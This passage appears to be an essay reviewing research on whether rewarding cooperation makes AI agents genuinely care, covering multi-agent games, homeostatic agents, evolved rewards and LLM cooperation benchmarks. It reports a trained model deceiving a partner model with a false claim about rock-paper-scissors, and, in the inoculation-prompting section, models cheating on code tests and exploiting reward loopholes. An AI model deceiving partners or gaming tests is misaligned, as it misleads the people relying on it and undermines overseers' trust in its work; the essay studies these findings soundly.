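This w is part of the reward, whereas Ana cares about Ben if his welfare has weight in her aims. An agent may learn to aim at something other than what its reward measures.

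How large w must be for Ana to pull at the tray depends on what Ben does. If Ben pulls, Ana's reward is 3 + 3w for pulling and 5 for slacking, so pulling is better once w exceeds 2/3. If Ben slacks, her reward is 5w for pulling and 1 + w for slacking, so pulling is better once w exceeds 1/4. With a w of 0.5, she would pull only if Ben slacked.

### Agents paid only for their own results

Small neural networks that learn from their own payoffs usually end up always defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested several open language models and found that every one began by scoring above the level of mutual defection and drifted down towards it during training. This happened even though language models learn from many examples of human cooperation before anyone trains them on a game.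 Each model played against itself, with each player's own score as its reward, and the two actions were called A and B to make the game harder to recognise.

They also invented a game in which two players exchange messages and then divide ten coins each round. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine which player values each coin at 10 and which values it at 1. After talking, each player asks for a number of coins, and if the requests total more than ten, they share the coins in proportion to their requests. Both do best over time if they tell the truth and let whoever values the coins more take them all, which brings each an average of 50 a round. The trained models told each other honestly what they held, but then both asked for all ten coins. Each got five, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

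A player can also pursue its own payoff while allowing for the way its partner learns. Piche and colleagues used a method called Advantage Alignment, which adds the partner's gain to the training signal with a changing weight. Roughly,

w = β × the agent's own recent gains.

Here β sets the strength of the effect, and a gain is a result better than expected. Training strengthens actions that benefit the partner when the agent has been doing well (w is positive) and actions that hurt the partner when it has been doing badly (w is negative). The mathematics behind this requires only that partners respond to how the agent treats them, although the result looks like gratitude and resentment.

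The table gives average scores in the coin game. "Selfish" models learned from their own scores, "summed" models learned from the sum of both players' scores (w = 1), and "reciprocal" models were trained with Advantage Alignment.

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish with selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed with summed | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed with selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
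| Reciprocal with reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocal with selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocal with summed | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The last row is the most relevant to Ana. The reciprocal models had learned that cooperation is rewarded, yet they took more than their share from partners that gave freely. They did the same in a similar game without messages, where they scored 134 and a partner that always cooperated scored 102.7. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, they cooperated with such a partner. Scores also varied a good deal between training runs, and two of the eight reciprocal runs produced greedy models.

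Another experiment changed only the partner. A model that learned from its own score played the coin game against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from OpenAI that was set to reason only briefly and did no further learning. The learner came to exploit the larger model, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins, which the larger model accepted. When the same kind of learner played against a reciprocal model instead, it learned to cooperate, because no other strategy scored higher.

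That second learner is a fairly pure case of rewarded cooperation. Moving it to the gullible partner afterwards would have tested whether its long training in cooperation had made any difference, but Piche and colleagues didn't report such a test.

### When a partner's distress enters the reward

Setting w above zero makes agents help, as expected. It is less obvious whether an agent that can see its partner is in trouble also needs w above zero to help. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, studied this question with simulated agents that must keep their energy at a healthy level. An agent's "drive" measures how far its body is from that level, and reward is proportional to the fall in drive from one moment to the next.

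In the simplest version, one agent has food and the other, its partner, can't reach any or do anything else. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy turns low with a probability of 0.1 per step. The agent with the food can eat it or pass it to its partner. Yoshida and Man compared four designs:

- The agent's reward depended only on its own energy.
- The agent could also observe its partner's energy, but this didn't affect its reward.
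- The agent couldn't observe its partner's energy, but half of the partner's drive counted as its own (w = 0.5).
- The agent could observe its partner's energy, and half of the partner's drive counted as its own.

Only the designs with a shared drive reliably produced agents that kept both bodies functioning. The agent that could observe its partner's hunger but didn't share it did little better than the one that couldn't observe it.

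Low energy gives a drive of about 3.00 and high energy about 0.05, a difference of 2.94. When the agent's energy is high and its partner's is low, passing the food carries a one-in-ten risk that the agent's own energy will drop, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 2.94 = 0.29. If w is 0.5, the agent gains 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47 in return. If w is 0, it gains nothing, so it can see when passing would help its partner but has no reason to pass.

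In this version, the result follows almost entirely from the design, as Yoshida and Man's own analysis shows. The partner can never repay anything, so an agent that looks after only itself should always eat. The experiment clearly demonstrates that knowing about distress is different from minding it, but it couldn't have shown that rewarded cooperation fails to produce care, because it didn't reward cooperation.

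In a more elaborate version, both agents could move around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. This gave a selfish agent some reason to keep its partner alive, but the agents without a shared drive still didn't learn to help. However, each agent had only a 0.0005 chance of an accident per step, or about 5% over 100 steps, and the agents gave little weight to rewards further away than that. A selfish agent could expect its help to be returned too rarely and too late to make helping worthwhile. More frequent accidents would have tested Ana's case better.

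Agents that shared their partner's drive but couldn't observe its energy passed food often, whether or not the partner was hungry. They had learned that passing food tended to reduce the drive they shared, but they had no information about whom it helped. Agents that could also observe the partner passed food more selectively, when its energy was low, which looks more like care. Even so, their reward was relief from a drive that had become partly their own, and they had no way to switch off the connection. An agent that acted only for relief would have used such a switch, just as Batson's distressed students left when they could.

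Yoshida and Man also dealt with part of Byrnes's labelling problem. They gave each agent a "face", five numbers produced from its internal state by a rule that was the same for every agent. The agent learned to infer its own energy from its own face, then used what it had learned to infer its partner's energy. In a small grid world, pairs in which the agent both observed and shared the partner's inferred state lasted more than 2,600 steps on average, compared with about 350 when the agent only observed it. This is close to Byrnes's idea that a brain labels other people's feelings by learning from its own. However, the programmers had already specified which numbers were a face and where to add the result. An untrained face reader also prolonged the partner's life in the grid world, which surprised Yoshida and Man and which they couldn't fully explain.

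The summed models in the coin game, which had a w of 1, cooperated almost perfectly with each other but were easily exploited by selfish models. Piche and colleagues treat this as a weakness, and it is one for anyone who has to rely on such a model. But a summed model and a selfish one together score 17.5 + 50.6 = 68.1 points, whereas two selfish models score 55, so an agent that counts its partner's coins as its own does better by giving way. If care means a high w for everyone, it includes some willingness to let others take advantage. Byrnes's circuit would avoid part of this, since it lowers or reverses w when a friend becomes an enemy.

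### Rewards that come from selection

In both designs so far, a person chose w. Humans had no programmer. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated how natural selection might have chosen a reward function instead. They separated fitness, which determines which reward functions survive, from reward, which is all the agent learns from during its life.

In one experiment, an agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the corners differed from life to life. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking didn't add fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty. The experiment tested 3,240 reward functions, and those that depended only on eating produced lower fitness than many that also punished thirst. The best one gave −0.05 to an agent that was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to one that was only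 hungry. The difference of 0.04 was close to ideal, because making drinking too attractive left the agent too little time to eat.

In the other experiment, food could appear in two boxes, but in one condition it appeared only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function made opening boxes rewarding in itself. Agents with that reward opened boxes for 10,000 steps before they found anything to eat, so they were ready when the food appeared. Their interest in boxes couldn't have been a learned value that spread from food, because there hadn't been any food yet.

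Singh and colleagues conclude that adaptation happens at two levels. Selection builds into the reward function facts that hold in every life, such as that thirst prevents eating, while each agent learns the facts that vary, such as which corner has the water. Their agents lived alone, but the same division fits Byrnes's account of Ana fairly well. Her ancestors nearly always lived among people whose welfare affected their own, but the particular people changed in every generation. Selection could therefore have made a friend's happiness rewarding and left her to learn that Ben is a friend.

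*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) applied the same idea to groups. Groups of five agents, drawn from a population of 50, played one of two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean the water supply, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so agents that pick quickly soon strip the field. Each agent's reward was its own score plus the output of a tiny neural network whose inputs were every player's recent earnings. Selection could adjust this network so that other players' earnings raised the agent's reward, lowered it or had no effect.

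Agents without the network ended up with a group total of 0 in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest, which is what a group gets by picking as fast as it can. Giving every agent its own evolving network hardly helped when partners were random, because selection for individual success produced selfish rewards. Two arrangements worked much better:

- Cooperative agents played mainly with other cooperative agents.
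- All five players in a game shared one reward network, and selection kept the networks whose groups earned most in total.

In the shared arrangement, selection acted on the agents' behaviour using individual scores and on their rewards using the group's score. In Cleanup, it produced a simple solution in which agents found other agents' rewards rewarding, in effect a positive w. The Harvest networks were more complicated, with large weights of opposite sign, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because agents there also had to stop others from taking too many apples. Selection for group success therefore doesn't always produce plain goodwill.

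These results support the claim that selection for cooperation can build a social reward into a genome, as long as cooperators tend to meet each other or selection acts on whole groups. The experiments barely test the separate claim that rewarded cooperation can build care within one life. The agents without an evolved reward learned no concern for one another, but in Cleanup they never started cooperating. Nobody cleaned, so no apples grew, and the agents had no reward for cooperation from which concern could have spread, whereas Ana ate nearly every morning.

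The two levels were also less separate than they are in animals, because successful agents passed on what they had learned as well as the settings of their learning. The reward network also received everybody's exact earnings, so agents did not need to evolve a way to tell how others were doing from a face or a voice. Wang and colleagues propose replacing this information with something like a smile or frown. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation with more lifelike selection, in which agents inherit a reward function from a parent and reproduce or die according to their age and energy instead of a central ranking. However, the rewards in that simulation are for eating and moving, not for helping.

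### Kindness that stops learning

Over-generalised kindness is most likely to last in language models, since most of them have stopped learning by the time anyone uses them. It can still be lost if somebody trains a model further. Piche and colleagues used models that already had cooperative habits, and training the models on their own scores removed those habits.

The change can also go the other way, from selfish to moral strategies. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with several rewards, one of which was the sum of both players' payoffs. They found that moral rewards could make a model abandon a selfish strategy it had learned earlier. When they tested the trained models on four other two-player, two-action games, some of the moral strategies carried over.

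In one of those games, the action that corresponded to cooperation lowered the players' joint payoff. A model pursuing a high joint payoff should have switched actions, but the model trained on joint payoff kept choosing the cooperative one. Swapping the labels of the two actions also reversed its choice, which suggests that training had partly taught it which word to output. It resembles the Ana who keeps speaking kindly after kind words have begun to make Ben worse.

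This counts against a simple version of Byrnes's view as well as against his opponents. The reward did depend on the other player's payoff, with a w of 1, but the model still learned something cruder than concern for that payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, choosing the cooperative action also raised the total payoff, so the reward did not distinguish between the two aims. Further training on the same reward in the new game would have corrected the model's mistake. A brain that continues to learn from a social reward gets such corrections all the time, whereas a model that has stopped learning keeps both its kindness and its errors.

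*MoralReason* (2025) also argues that the new games were so similar to the original that success in them proves little about generalisation, and it criticises the research for looking only at the model's output and ignoring its reasoning. But training can shape reasoning too. For *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers wrote step-by-step examples of how a purely self-interested player and a morally motivated one would think through a prisoner's dilemma, then trained GPT-4o on one set or the other. This shifted its choices in the intended direction, though not consistently. A model trained on examples of moral reasoning will tend to give moral reasons, whatever produces its choices.

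More cooperative behaviour doesn't always produce better results for everyone. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), the small model Qwen3-4B never succeeded as part of a team in two games about shared resources. After researchers optimised it for a social goal, its teams usually succeeded. Across the games, however, more of the intended cooperative acts did not reliably improve the team's success or welfare.

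### The last round and the size of the stakes

Developers have already trained the well-known commercial models on a mixture of rewards, so researchers can at least observe how those models behave when cooperation no longer brings a reward. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 of them on 38 games. The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as Ana and Ben's mornings, and the instructions specified ten rounds.

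In the games that measured cooperation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and did so 56.9% of the time in the tenth. Google's Gemini 3 Pro began at 86.9%, stayed above 54% up to the ninth round, and fell to zero in the tenth. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time throughout. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time when they know a round is the last.

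Gemini 3 Pro behaved almost exactly like the selfish planner who is kind to Ben until the last meal. In its written reasoning, it mentioned trust and reputation in the early rounds, then strategy and defection at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 still mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in the last round. Affonso suggests that cooperation may work as a terminal value in such a model, but grants that the model may just not tend to reason backwards from the end of the game. A player hardly needs to do that in the last round, since it only has to notice that no round follows. Still, habit alone would explain the result, and a model that defects 43% of the time in the final round isn't acting on a very firm concern for its partner.

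In Affonso's comparison, a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. Training evidently matters a great deal. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% in OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's models. The comparison can't identify which rewards made the difference, because the companies' training methods differ in many ways. Training for reasoning may be one influence. *CoopEval* (2026) cites a 2025 paper whose title reports that reasoning models "become free-riders" in games about contributing to a common fund. If so, these models resemble the participants in *Habits of Virtue* whose generosity depended on not stopping to think.

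Changing the size of the payoffs is an even simpler test. Multiplying every payoff by ten also multiplies own payoff + w × other's payoff by ten, so neither a selfish player nor a caring one should change its choice. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that scaling the payoffs substantially changed how much models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models, and that the effect depended on the language of the instructions. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. It is hard to attribute any stable w to a player that behaves like this. Affonso's percentages may also depend partly on the numbers in the instructions.

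### The same conduct under a different description

What a model learns from a rewarded act can also depend on the instructions it was given about the act. In 2025, Anthropic published work on inoculation prompting, a technique in which trainers explicitly ask for a bad behaviour that the training examples contain. Suppose the examples include computer code that passes its tests by cheating. If the trainers ask for ordinary good code, the model learns to cheat when people want good code. If they ask for cheating, the model is less likely to cheat later, when nobody has asked for it.

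Tan and colleagues, who worked on the method at the same time and proposed its name, found that it could make a model learn only one of two traits. It could also keep narrow training in bad conduct from making a model behave badly in general. Azarbal and colleagues used it during reinforcement learning, which trains a model through reward, and found that it could reduce the exploitation of loopholes. However, it can be difficult to choose an effective instruction in advance, and longer training weakened the effect in some cases.

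A likely explanation is that an instruction to cheat already accounts for the cheating, so training does less to change how the model behaves without the instruction. The same might be true of kindness. Two copies of a model could earn identical rewards for comforting a simulated Ben, one after reading that comfort wins points and the other after reading that Ben is miserable and needs a friend. The first copy's kindness could depend on the points and stop without them, while the second copy might go on comforting people who had nothing to offer.

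If that happened, rewarding cooperation would have produced kindness that outlasted the reward, and the history of payoffs alone wouldn't explain it. But the second copy would also rely on what it had learned about friendship from human writing, most of it by people who already cared about someone. The reward might only have brought out an existing pattern, as may also have happened in Zhang and Hackel's experiment.

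### A partner with nothing at stake

None of these studies tested concern separately from behavior. In most of the games, the partner was another program, and its welfare was a number of points that it couldn't use or enjoy. A model could care about people and still have no reason to give up points for such a partner. It could also give points away because people in stories are usually generous. Yoshida and Man's simulated agents at least had bodies that could fail, but the researchers measured how long those bodies lasted and how often food changed hands. They did not test what the helper would do if it could end its own discomfort more easily.

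A better experiment would train two copies of one model, one on its own score and the other on the sum of its own and its partner's scores, in games where the two rewards favoured the same conduct. The copies would then cooperate in the same way for different reasons. Researchers could test both with a helpless partner, or in situations where the usual kindness did harm. They could also examine each copy's internal workings, which is much easier with a language model than with Ana, and change the copy's estimate of its partner's distress separately from its estimate of the chance of being seen.
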